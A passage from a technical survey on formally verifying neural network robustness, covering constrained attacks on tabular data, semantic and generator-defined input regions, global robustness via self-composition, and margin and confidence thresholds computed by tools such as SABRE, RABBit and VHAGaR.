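| Run the same attack, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| Recompute the instalment after every step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| Also freeze columns that the borrower can't change | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |

PR-AUC measures how well the network ranks defaults above other loans. It was 0.308 without an attack, so the network looks almost unaffected after filtering. This is because an attack that ignores the constraints rarely produces a valid record. When the attack respected the constraints at every step, it found hundreds of times as many valid records.

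Freezing columns increased the count, even though it gives the attacker fewer options, because it mainly prevented the attack from altering columns in ways that made the record invalid. It barely changed how often the attack succeeded. With the instalment recomputed, 73.2% of the label changes were on valid records, which implies about 2,830 label changes in total, almost exactly the number after freezing.

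On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments, freezing columns had the opposite effect. Repairing the categories after each step raised the count from 0 to 93.7, and freezing columns then reduced it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues say the count dropped because the network relies mostly on columns the attacker cannot control.

This experiment can't test changes of category, though. The repair sets the largest value in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0. At ε = 0.1, a value of 1 can't fall below 0.9 and a value of 0 can't rise above 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category. The counts are also only lower bounds, because they come from an attack.

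*TabularBench*, which covers more than 200 models on five datasets, provides broader evidence that attacks should enforce the constraints. On its credit-scoring data, five architectures with ordinary training had accuracies between 66.4% and 69.5%, but their accuracy under a constrained attack ranged from 0% to 53.6%. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones, so testing with unconstrained attacks can't replace testing with constrained ones.

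Another approach gives implausible records less weight. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, count a successful attack in full if it moves the record less than a threshold distance. The threshold is the sum of 2 for each categorical column and the absolute median of each numerical column. Changing a category counts as a distance of 2, so an attack can change every category and still count in full if it leaves the numbers unchanged. This region is much looser than one defined by explicit constraints.

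Proofs over tabular regions can also be vacuous. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports global robustness proofs on census data that hold the categories fixed and allow limited changes to the numerical columns. The solver returned the lowest confidence above which the label was stable. For larger changes, no valid input produced the returned confidence, so the guarantee may not have applied to any record.

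### Brightness, translation and occlusion

Some changes to an image are large in every pixel-based norm but don't affect its meaning. For example, if a sharp black-and-white edge moves by one pixel, the L-infinity distance is 1. Raising ε to include such changes doesn't work, because at ε = 0.5 the region around every image contains the same uniform grey image.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead write the perturbed image y as a function of x and a few parameters. For brightness, they add one variable b and one equation per pixel, yᵢ = xᵢ + b, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. For translation, each pixel takes the value of the pixel a given number of rows and columns away, or 0 if that lies outside the image. The shifts are whole numbers, so there are finitely many cases, each with linear equations. Occlusion sets a block of pixels to 0. For example, they use the solver to find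 how large the margin for "2" must be, across all images in the full box, so that blackening a 3 × 3 square at the centre can't change the label to "3".

These constraints define how y depends on x, so they work with any region for x. But a proof covers only changes that follow the formula exactly. Before clipping, the brighter and darker versions of one image form a line segment in 784 dimensions. A brighter version with slight camera noise lies off that line, so the proof doesn't cover it.

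### The region that a network assigns to a class

A region can also consist of all inputs to which the network assigns the same label. Li and colleagues define the decision region of a class as the inputs where that class scores higher than every other class. The solver needs only the network and one inequality per competing class, without any data.

A decision region is a problematic choice because the network under test defines it. On the toy network, the region for A runs from 0 to 4. If y must lie in this region, the network passes automatically because it labels every input there A. If y may lie outside the region, the network fails at x = 0 for every positive ε. Li and colleagues add that a decision region may cross the true boundary between two classes, where the label should change.

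Li and colleagues describe each class with a probabilistic program, which generates new examples by drawing random values in a structured way. Experts can build their knowledge of the class into that structure. In the experiment, the program generated handwritten characters from 50 classes, in the style of the Omniglot dataset. For each character, they estimated p, the share of perturbations within ε that change the label. They then calculated the share of characters for which p is at most a threshold t.

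With 800 characters, this share was 95.0% for t = 10⁻⁵, 86.4% for t = 10⁻¹⁰ and 73.5% for t = 10⁻¹⁵. So an estimated 26.5% of the characters have adversarial examples, although these may be too rare for random testing to find. Plain sampling with 100,000 perturbations per character took about the same time, roughly two hours, to process only 25 characters, and it couldn't measure p at the two lower thresholds.

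These figures are estimates, despite the word "certifying" in the title. An algorithm for rare events measured p for 60 of the characters, and a regression on the margins predicted p for the other 740. Local robustness requires p = 0, which the results don't prove for any character.

### The outputs of a generative model

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, let a trained neural network define the realistic images. A generator G turns a short vector of random numbers z, called noise, into an image. Feeding this image into the classifier joins the two into one larger network, whose input is z. With a separate generator G_c for each class c, the classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class,

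Pr[for all z′ with d(z, z′) ≤ ε: label(G_c(z′)) = c] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over random draws of z. ε limits the change in the noise, not in the pixels, and δ is the share of draws allowed to fail. For each draw, the solver receives the joined network and a small box around z.

The full check took too long. Checking a single box took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes on a medium-sized network, and a decent estimate needed tens of thousands of boxes. At one minute each, 10,000 boxes would take a week. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore dropped the perturbations and measured how often classifiers labelled generated digits correctly. They used one set of generators trained on ordinary MNIST digits and another trained on those digits plus rotated, sheared and shifted copies ("augmented" data). Some of the classifiers were also trained on augmented data.

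| Classifier | Correct on plain generators | Correct on augmented generators | Correct on MNIST test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plain training | 98.89% | 92.82% | 99.79% |
| Large, plain training | 99.38% | 93.80% | 99.80% |
| Small, augmented training | 97.84% | 95.2% | 99.90% |
| Large, augmented training | 99.25% | 97.66% | 99.84% |
| Robust training (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.87% | 93.17% | 99.6% |
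| Robust training (Papernot and colleagues) | 99.64% | 94.78% | 99.17% |

The classifiers' test-set scores differ by at most 0.8 percentage points, while their scores on the augmented generators differ by almost 5. Generated images can therefore reveal differences between classifiers that look equally good on the test set.

A higher score may not always mean a better classifier. Five people looked at 100 generated digits and correctly identified 96 of them, while every classifier in the table scored above 96% on the plain generators. The "correct" label is the digit that the generator was trained to draw, so a classifier can be right about an image that people can't read. With only 100 images, however, the human figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

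The result also depends on the generator's training data. Switching from plain to augmented generators lowered the small classifier's score from 98.89% to 92.82%. The particular training run mattered little, since two sets of generators trained on separate halves of a larger digit dataset gave similar results.

Fijalkow and Gupta looked for failures of robustness by running attacks on the noise. Within a minute, they found pairs of nearby noise vectors whose images got different labels. These pairs prove that failures exist, but not that their share exceeds δ, so they don't refute (ε, δ)-robustness for any positive δ.

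Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, designed a proof over a region of generated images. Their network estimates a car's distance from a lane marker using a 16 × 16 black-and-white image. They trained a generator on 10,000 simulated images, with the distance and the car's angle to the line as its two inputs. The solver receives the generator joined to the estimation network, and a range for each input, divided into 400 cells. For each cell, it either proves that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of the true distance, returns a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion. A counterexample is a distance and an angle, so engineers can interpret it without looking at the image. The solver also searches two dimensions instead of 256.

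The proof holds only for images that the generator produces. Serrano and colleagues compared the generated images with the originals using a standard similarity index and got 0.823, where 1 means identical. The generator also has only two inputs, so it produces exactly one image for each position of the car. In a second experiment, they added noise inputs to represent gaps of different widths in the line. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a similar task, in which the inputs are a distance and four noise values and a second network has to recover the distance from the generated image.

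A failure in a joined network may come from either part. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) therefore assumes a trusted generator when checking an attribute detector, and a trusted detector when checking a generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends that people inspect both the generated changes and the counterexamples. Inspection can reveal unrealistic images, but it is less likely to reveal realistic images that the generator never produces. Those images are outside the region, so a proof doesn't cover them, though a proof over the full input box would.

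### Constraints on concepts

People usually describe a stop sign by its features rather than its pixels. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose rules such as "if the sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They train a small linear classifier for each feature on the values in one of the network's hidden layers, then add the classifiers to the original network as extra outputs for "red" and "octagonal". A solver searches for a small perturbation that keeps both of these outputs above their thresholds but pushes the "stop sign" output below its own.

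Every violation of this rule is also an ordinary failure to recognise a stop sign, so violations never outnumber ordinary failures. A proof of the rule therefore guarantees less than a proof that the network always recognises the sign, because the rule still holds if a perturbation makes the network miss both the octagon and the stop sign. The concept classifiers also make mistakes, so a violation may mean only that one of them wrongly detected red. Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed the method in a position paper without experiments.

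Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, tested changes of concept by switching randomly chosen concepts on or off inside a generator and producing the corresponding images. They compared a standard classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the concepts and then derives the label from them. On bird images with 15 concepts, the concept bottleneck model changed its label more often at every tested strength, but after correction for multiple tests, only the difference at five switched concepts was statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes, both models almost never changed their labels.

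Zhang and colleagues also compute a guarantee that switching any combination of concepts, up to a certain number, won't change the label. The guarantee applies to a majority vote over many randomly altered images, not to the classifier's label for a single image. Whether such stability is desirable depends on the concepts. Some of the 200 species in the bird dataset differ in only a few visible features, so switching five of the 15 concepts may turn one species into another, in which case the label should change.

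## Bounding how far outputs can move between nearby inputs

The pair condition fails at any decision boundary, but the scores on either side of the boundary may be almost equal. Katz and colleagues therefore define global robustness by scores instead of labels:

for all x, y in R: if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then |s_c(x) − s_c(y)| ≤ η for every class c

Here s_c is the score of class c and η is the output tolerance. On the toy network, the score of A is x, so it changes by at most 1.5 between inputs within 1.5 of each other. The score of B is constant. The network therefore has the property at ε = 1.5 for any η of at least 1.5.

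Katz and colleagues want a large ε and a small η, but expect the two to depend on each other. In a box-shaped region, we can get from any input to any other in steps of at most ε. Each step changes a score by at most η, so if η were 0, every score would be constant. Inputs in the unit box are at most 1 apart in L-infinity distance, so at ε = 0.1 ten steps are enough, and no score can vary by more than 10η over the region.

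### Two copies in one constraint system

Like the pair condition, this is a two-safety property, because only a pair of inputs can violate it. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, classify it as a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of a network. Another example is fairness, where two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as age should get the same decision. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, describe self-composition, the general method for checking such properties. It duplicates the network and treats the two copies as one larger network whose input is the pair (x, y).

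For the score property, the solver receives four groups of constraints:

- the constraints of the first copy, with input x
- the same constraints with new variables for the second copy, with input y
- −ε ≤ xᵢ − yᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate
- the negated property: for some class, the two scores differ by more than η

The property holds if there is no solution, and any solution is a counterexample. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) instead drops the last group of constraints and maximises the difference between the two scores. The maximum is the smallest η for which the property holds.

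Many verifiers accept only a box of inputs and one condition on the output. Boetius and Leue fit the property to this format by adding a small hand-built network at each end. The input network takes x and a change t, with every coordinate of t between −ε and ε, and produces the pair x and x + t, clipping x + t to the region. The output network computes η minus the largest score difference, which is non-negative exactly when the pair satisfies the property. Both can be built from ReLUs, since max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + b.

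Doubling a network with k ReLUs squares the number of possible ReLU states, from 2^k to 4^k. The large region also makes verification harder, because more ReLUs can change state in it than in a small box around one input. In 2017, Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen nodes.

Katz and colleagues suggested dividing the region and checking the pieces on separate machines. This would miss pairs of inputs that straddle a border, unless neighbouring pieces overlap by ε. For the time being, they recommended applying the tolerance η around single inputs, which needs only one copy of the network. At one input of an ACAS Xu network, with ε = 0.018, the property failed for η = 0.02 and held for η = 0.03. The proof took over ten hours on one machine and two and a half hours on five.

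### Tracking differences through the layers

Approximation is faster, but the obvious way to approximate is very loose. Wang and colleagues show this on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + x₂)

output = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

At ε = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. If we bound each copy separately, h₁ and h₂ both range from 0 to 1.5, so the output does too, and subtracting the two output ranges gives a possible change of 1.5. This is 7.5 times the true value because the calculation does not use the fact that the two inputs are close together.

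The interleaved encoding keeps this fact by adding a variable for the difference between each pair of matching neurons. At a weighted sum, the constants cancel, and the new difference is the same weighted sum of the previous layer's differences. At a ReLU whose inputs in the two copies are z and z + Δ, the outputs differ by

D = max(0, z + Δ) − max(0, z)

If the ReLU is active in both copies, D = Δ. If it is inactive in both, D = 0. If it is active in only one, D lies between these values. So D is between 0 and Δ for every z, which means a ReLU can shrink a difference but never enlarge it or reverse its sign.

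In the example, the input to each hidden ReLU changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so h₁ and h₂ each change by at most 0.15 too. Their difference changes by at most 0.3, and the last ReLU can't enlarge this change, so the bound falls from 1.5 to 0.3.

It is still too high because it lets h₁ rise and h₂ fall by the full 0.15 at the same time. That would require x₂ to rise for h₁ and fall for h₂. To keep track of such conflicts, Wang and colleagues use linear constraints instead of plain ranges. If Δ lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

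l(u − Δ) ÷ (u − l) ≤ D ≤ u(Δ − l) ÷ (u − l)

These two lines enclose every value of D between 0 and Δ. With l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, they give D₁ ≤ (Δ₁ + 0.15)/2 and D₂ ≥ (Δ₂ − 0.15)/2, so

D₁ − D₂ ≤ 0.15 + (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2

If x₁ changes by a and x₂ by b, then Δ₁ − Δ₂ = 1.5a − 0.5b, which is at most 0.2. So h₁ − h₂ changes by at most 0.25. The upper line for the last ReLU, with the earlier range of −0.3 to 0.3, gives (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275, the bound that Wang and colleagues report. The tighter range of −0.25 to 0.25 would give a bound of 0.25.

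The gain is largest when the two inputs are identical. Athavale and colleagues give an example in their paper on differential zonotopes, which track differences in a similar way. For the two-input network from the first section, subtracting separate bounds allows a difference between −1 and 1, while tracking the difference gives exactly 0.

For larger networks, Wang and colleagues solve these problems for a few layers at a time, and encode ReLUs exactly, as either active or inactive, only where the linear constraints are loosest. They tested the method with ε = 0.001 on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. With 16 hidden neurons, Reluplex took eight hours, a mixed integer program 0.8 seconds and the new method one second. With 32, Reluplex didn't finish within a day, the mixed integer program took 74 seconds and the new method five. With 64, neither exact method finished within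 a day, and the new method took 50 seconds. Where the exact η was known, the new method's η was 13% to 40% too high.

Their largest network, an MNIST classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons, took three and a half hours at ε = 2/255. For one of its outputs, they proved η = 1.521, while the largest change an attack found was 0.519. The smallest valid η lies between these two values. The attack started only from images in the dataset, whereas the proof covers the whole input domain, so we can't tell from the gap how loose the proven bound is.

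### Splitting on the sign of a difference

RaVeN, a verifier that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, tightens the bounds by also using what is known about each copy. If a ReLU is inactive in both copies, RaVeN sets D to 0, and if it is active in both, it sets D to Δ. It approximates D only where the ReLU's state is undecided in at least one copy. But RaVeN bounds the network only once and cannot refine an inconclusive result.

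*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* adds this refinement in a tool called SABRE. SABRE splits on the sign of Δ, whereas most branch-and-bound verifiers split a ReLU into its active and inactive states. If Δ ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ D ≤ Δ, and if Δ ≤ 0, then Δ ≤ D ≤ 0. These constraints are linear and tighter than the two sloping lines.

One such split is enough to solve the example from Wang and colleagues. We split on the sign of Δ₁:

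- If Δ₁ ≥ 0, then D₁ ≤ Δ₁, so D₁ − D₂ ≤ Δ₁ + (0.15 − Δ₂)/2 = 1.25a + 0.075, which is at most 0.2.
- If Δ₁ ≤ 0, then D₁ ≤ 0, so D₁ − D₂ ≤ (0.15 − Δ₂)/2, which is at most 0.15.

The bound is now 0.2, the exact value.

A small example in SABRE compares the two kinds of split. After a split on a single ReLU, the output difference lies between −0.15 and 0.15. After a split on a difference, it lies between −0.067 and 0.15. If both inputs range over the same region, as in the definition, the second result proves η = 0.067. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of the output difference, so a difference above 0.067 would imply another below −0.067, which the lower bound rules out.

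SABRE remains incomplete. Even after splitting on every difference, it may be unable to prove a true property, because the sign of Δ doesn't determine D. If Δ = 0.1, for example, D can be anything from 0 to 0.1, depending on z. Splitting every ReLU in both copies would eventually settle each case, but could take far more splits.

The evaluation used 817 problems on five networks: one for ACAS Xu, two for MNIST (one fully connected, one convolutional), one for CIFAR-10 and one for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. RaVeN ran first, and the other methods ran on the problems it left unsolved. Two of these methods split single ReLUs. One chooses them with an established rule applied to each copy separately, and the other with SABRE's rule, which estimates how much each split would tighten the final bound. A third splits on randomly chosen differences.

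| Network | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by ReLU splits, established rule | Added by ReLU splits, SABRE's rule | Added by random difference splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 44 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 8 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 9 |

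SABRE solved 204 problems beyond the 115 that RaVeN solved, about twice as many additional problems as either method that splits ReLUs. It was also faster on four of the five networks. On the ACAS Xu problems that at least one of these three methods solved, SABRE used 34% of the seven-minute limit on average, compared with 88% and 89% for the two ReLU-splitting methods. Together, RaVeN and SABRE still solved only 39% of all the problems.

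On CIFAR-10, splitting ReLUs worked better overall, but the result depended on ε. At ε = 1/256, SABRE solved 5 additional problems and the other two methods solved 16 each. At ε = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 more and the other two solved 4 each. The paper's explanation is that the differences are already small at a small ε, so splitting on them gains little, and that the CIFAR-10 network has unusually many ReLUs with undecided states.

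Each region in the image problems was a small box around one image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the box extended between 2/256 and 12/256 in each direction. A proof covers all pairs of images within that box, but no images outside it. Only the ACAS Xu problems used regions based on the conditions in which the system operates.

### What the bound guarantees

The property suits networks whose output is a physical quantity, because η then has the same unit and an engineer can compare it with a known tolerance. Wang and colleagues did this for a simulated car that follows another car and estimates the distance with a camera. They showed that the car stays safe as long as the estimate is wrong by at most 0.14, on a scale where safe distances run from 0.5 to 1.9. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, they proved η = 0.0568. The network's error on unperturbed images was at most 0.0730, so the total error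 is at most 0.1298, which is within the tolerance.

In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of this size, the error never exceeded 0.14. At 5/255 it sometimes exceeded 0.14, although the car stayed safe, and at 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state. The weakest part of the argument is the 0.0730, which is the largest error on a dataset and not a proven bound. An error of 0.084 on another image would use up the tolerance.

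For a classifier, the property doesn't fix the label, but it does protect inputs with a large enough margin. Suppose x has label a and margin m, so that s_a(x) − s_c(x) ≥ m for every other class c. If y is in the region and within ε of x, the score of a can fall by at most η and the score of c can rise by at most η:

s_a(y) − s_c(y) ≥ (s_a(x) − η) − (s_c(x) + η) ≥ m − 2η

If m is greater than 2η, the right-hand side is positive, and y also gets label a.

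On the toy network at ε = 1.5, η is 1.5, so the rule guarantees a stable label only for inputs with a margin above 3.0. The margin is |x|, and the label actually can't change if |x| is above 1.5. The rule therefore covers a quarter of the range from −4 to 4, although the label is stable on five eighths of it. The rule misses the rest because it allows for a rise of 1.5 in the score of B, which is constant.

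A separate tolerance for each class avoids this loss here. The threshold for classes a and c is then η_a + η_c, which on the toy network is 1.5 + 0 = 1.5. For the large MNIST network, Wang and colleagues report tolerances of 1.521 and 1.175 for two of the ten outputs, so a lead of more than 2.70 between these two classes is safe. Bounding the change in s_a − s_c directly is never looser if the bounds are exact, but it requires a separate calculation for every pair of classes.

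η also depends on how the network expresses its scores. If the toy network gave x/2 to A and −x/2 to B, every label and margin would stay the same, but η would fall to 0.75 and the 2η rule would give the true threshold. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies η by ten without changing any label. A smaller η therefore doesn't show that one classifier is more robust than another unless we also compare their margins. The same is true of a Lipschitz constant, which gives a valid η for every ε at once. Definitions that require the same label wherever the network is confident put the label back into the property itself.

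### One perturbation for many inputs

Verifiers also need to link several runs of the network when an attacker must add the same perturbation to many inputs, such as a fixed pattern over every image from a camera. Such a perturbation is called a universal adversarial perturbation. In *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh seek the lowest accuracy on k given images that any single perturbation within ε can cause.

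On the toy network with ε = 1.5, a change of −1.2 flips the label of the input 1, and a change of 1.2 flips the label of the input −1. A verifier that treats the inputs separately therefore can't guarantee that either keeps its label, so it can only guarantee an accuracy of 0%. But no single change δ flips both labels, because δ would have to be both below −1 and at least 1. The worst accuracy when the same change is applied to both inputs is therefore 50%.

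RABBit can prove this without trying every δ. It computes a lower bound on each input's margin that is linear in δ, then looks for a weighted average of these bounds that is never negative. On the toy network, the margins in favour of the original labels are 1 + δ and 1 − δ. Their average is always 1, so for each δ, at least one margin is positive. For larger networks, RABBit splits ReLUs to tighten the linear bounds.

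The region here is the set of allowed perturbations to images fixed in advance. Suresh and colleagues note that the result for k randomly chosen images can serve as a statistical estimate for the whole distribution, but it is a proof only for those k images.

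## Requiring the same label wherever the network is confident

The 2η rule protects labels only indirectly. Requiring nearby inputs to always share a label would be more direct, but on a connected region only a classifier that assigns one label throughout can meet that requirement. The usable versions therefore require a stable label only where the network is confident.

### Why some nearby pair always disagrees

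A chain of steps, each no longer than ε, links any two inputs in a connected region, though the chain may wind. If the first input has label A and the last doesn't, the label changes at one of the steps. The inputs before and after that step are within ε of each other, so they violate the pair condition. A smaller ε requires more steps but leads to the same conclusion.

On the toy network with ε = 1.5, we can start at 4 and step to 2.5, 1 and −0.5. The last step is a violation, since 1 has label A and −0.5 has label B.

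As Athavale and colleagues explained in 2024, two earlier fairness verifiers avoided this problem: they split the region by category and compared only records in the same part. This works if the label depends only on the categories. If a numerical column such as income can change the label by itself, a chain of small steps within one part again leads to a violation.

### Confidence in one input or in both

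Near a decision boundary the top two scores are almost equal, so a well-behaved network should be unsure there. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues therefore exempted inputs with low confidence. Their property has a confidence threshold τ:

for all x, y in R: if d(x, y) ≤ ε and confidence(x) > τ, then label(x) = label(y)

Only x has to be confident. A violation is a confident prediction that a small change can turn into any other label, however doubtful the new prediction is. In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a weaker property, which requires confidence in both inputs:

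for all x, y in R: if d(x, y) ≤ ε, confidence(x) > τ and confidence(y) > τ, then label(x) = label(y)

They call the 2024 version asymmetric and the 2026 version symmetric. We will call them the one-input and two-input properties.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin instead of the softmax confidence, and ask for a number instead of a yes or no. For a given class and a given kind of change, they look for the smallest margin threshold m such that

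for every x in R with that label and a margin of at least m: no allowed change gives x a different label

With two classes, a margin of m corresponds to a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Confidence is therefore above τ exactly when the margin is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). On the toy network the margin is |x|, so we can work out all three thresholds for ε = 1.5:

- For the one-input property, the label of x can change only if |x| is at most 1.5. The threshold must exclude these inputs, so ln(τ/(1 − τ)) = 1.5 and τ ≈ 0.818.
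- For the two-input property, suppose x and y have different labels and both have margins above t. They are then more than 2t apart, so t = 0.75 is enough, and τ ≈ 0.679.
- For the margin property, the largest margin at which a label can change is 1.5. The smallest safe threshold is just above that.

For τ between 0.679 and 0.818, the network has the two-input property but not the one-input property. Athavale and colleagues use τ = 0.75 in their proof that the two differ. The input 1.1 has label A with confidence just above 0.75, but moving it by 1.5 gives −0.4, which has label B with confidence 0.60. This violates the one-input property. The two-input property still holds because confident inputs with different labels are at least 2.2 apart. Any network with the one-input property at τ also has the two-input property at τ and at every higher threshold.

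With more than two classes, confidence and margin no longer determine each other. For n classes, a margin of m allows any confidence from 1/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−m)) to 1/(1 + exp(−m)). A confidence above τ still implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), but a margin above that value does not guarantee a confidence above τ.

Like η, both kinds of threshold depend on the scale of the scores, so a network with a lower threshold isn't necessarily more robust. If we double the toy network's scores, the one-input threshold rises from 0.818 to 0.953, although the same inputs are safe. The share of inputs above the threshold is a better basis for comparison. On the toy network, this share is 62.5% for the one-input property and 81% for the two-input property, which covers more inputs but guarantees less about each.

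### Softmax in a constraint solver

Constraint solvers for ReLU networks accept linear equations and either-or conditions, but softmax contains exponentials. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues approximated it with pieces that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can handle. The softmax value of class i equals

1 / (1 + exp(L − sᵢ)), where L is the logarithm of the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all other classes

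L lies between the highest of the other scores and that score plus ln(n − 1). The verifier replaces L with the upper end of this range, which requires computing only a maximum. It then approximates the remaining S-shaped curve to within 0.005 using 35 line segments.

With two classes, L is simply the other score, so only the error from the line segments remains. With more classes, the gap between the two ends of the range can change the confidence by up to

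(√(n − 1) − 1) / (√(n − 1) + 1)

This error bound is a third for five classes and a half for ten. To guarantee the property at τ, the verifier has to prove it at a threshold lowered by the total error. With five classes and τ = 0.9, it has to prove the property for every approximate confidence above about 0.56. The verifier may then find counterexamples that don't violate the property at τ.

They tested the method on small networks for four tabular datasets. On German Credit, which labels loan applicants as good or bad risks, Marabou found counterexamples below a confidence of 0.7 and proved the one-input property above 0.75. For networks trained on census incomes, law school records and reoffending data, it proved the property at every tested confidence above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

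With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 exempts only inputs with nearly tied scores. To pass, a network must have nearly tied scores at every input within ε of a decision boundary. A proof at this threshold therefore needs careful interpretation, since the network may have very flat scores around its boundaries or no boundary in the region at all. For example, a network that gives every record the same label passes at any threshold.

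### Computing the smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the margin threshold with the tool VHAGaR. The definition covers every input, which an optimisation solver can't handle directly, so VHAGaR searches for the largest margin at which an allowed change can still alter the label. The smallest safe margin is larger than this by only the computer's rounding unit.

The search is a mixed integer program with two copies of the network, one for the input x and one for the changed input y. It uses the exact ReLU constraints of Tjeng and colleagues in both copies. For an original class c and a target class t, the program is:

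maximise m, subject to

- in the first copy, the score of c exceeds every other score by at least m
- in the second copy, the score of t exceeds every other score
- y results from x by an allowed change

For the toy network with ε = 1.5, original class A and target class B, the program increases x until no y within 1.5 of x can reach the boundary. It stops at x = 1.5 and m = 1.5.

The solver keeps two bounds on the answer and tightens both over time. Every pair x, y that it finds is a real counterexample, so the margin of x is a lower bound. The upper bound comes from solving relaxed versions of the problem, which rules out counterexamples with larger margins. If a user stops the run early, the label is provably stable at margins above the upper bound, but margins between the two bounds remain undecided.

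VHAGaR reduces the search in two ways, one of which is to add dependencies between matching neurons. Suppose the allowed change blackens the top left pixel of a 4 × 4 image, and the first layer has four ReLUs that each see one quarter of the image. Three of them receive the same pixels in both copies, so their values and states must match, which removes three either-or choices. The pixel that changes can only get darker, so the fourth neuron's value can't rise if that pixel's weight is positive. VHAGaR passes such relations from layer to layer where the weights allow it, and otherwise finds them by solving smaller optimisation problems. Unlike the linear constraints in the twin encoding by Wang and colleagues, these relations are exact, so they speed up the search without loosening the answer.

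The other technique is an attack that searches for both the starting image and the change, because the goal is to find the largest-margin image that an allowed change can flip. VHAGaR starts with 10,000 images of very different margins, some from a dataset and some random. It then uses gradient steps to adjust each image and its change together, raising the original's margin while pushing the changed version towards the target class. The largest margin among the successfully flipped images becomes a starting lower bound for the solver. If a ReLU has the same state in more than 95% of these images, the solver also receives that state as a hint.

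Without these two techniques, VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times slower. The dependencies account for most of the difference, since removing only the attack made it 1.7 times slower. For a black 3 × 3 square at the centre of MNIST images, the plain program had only narrowed the value to between 4% and 24% after three hours. With the dependencies, it found the exact value, 9%, in under a minute.

The evaluation covered six networks with between 20 and 2,077 neurons, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10. For every pair of original and target classes, the solver had three hours. These are some of the averages, as percentages of the largest margin that any image in the full input box can have:

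| Network | Allowed change | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes | Largest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons, adversarially trained | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 57% | 58% | 3.9 | 73% |
| MNIST, 100 neurons, adversarially trained | Every pixel by up to 0.1 | 80% | 81% | 0.4 | 73% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23% | 44% | 180 | 30% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Black 5 × 5 square in the corner | 9% | 9% | 0.8 | 30% |
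| MNIST, 550 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 80% | 81% | 1.6 | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 25% | 4.9 | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | Every pixel by up to 0.05 | 30% | 59% | 178 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Black 5 × 5 square in the corner | 15% | 18% | 26 | 43% |

The last column shows whether a threshold is useful in practice. On the 550-neuron MNIST network, even the real digits it classifies most confidently have an average margin of 30%, while the threshold for a rotation by 10° is about 80%, so the proof is correct but typically covers no real digit. The threshold for the black square in the corner is 9%, which many digits can exceed.

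Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the high thresholds for small rotations and shifts counterintuitive. The thresholds are probably high because the full input box includes noise images. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel barely changes it, but the same shift turns a fine checkerboard into its negative, and a network may be very confident about both patterns.

The thresholds also vary between pairs of classes. If the 550-neuron network labels an image "5" with a margin above 2, a black 5 × 5 square at the centre can't change the label to "4". Ruling out a change to "0" requires a margin above 13. An engineer who can tolerate some confusions but not others can use these separate values.

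For comparison, they extended Marabou to search for the same threshold by repeatedly halving a range. After three hours, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These averages appear to be in raw score units, so networks with large scores dominate both. The largest possible margin is 3.3 on one network and 147 on another. Marabou's average upper bound also exceeded the largest possible margin for every network and change in the main comparison. On average, it had proved stability only at margins that no image can reach, so the size of its gap means little beyond that.

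Checking 70,000 dataset images was much faster than running VHAGaR but gave lower bounds that were 9.2 times smaller on average. Among the images whose label a small change can flip, the one the network classifies most confidently is usually not in the dataset.

### Following a pair of inputs with zonotopes

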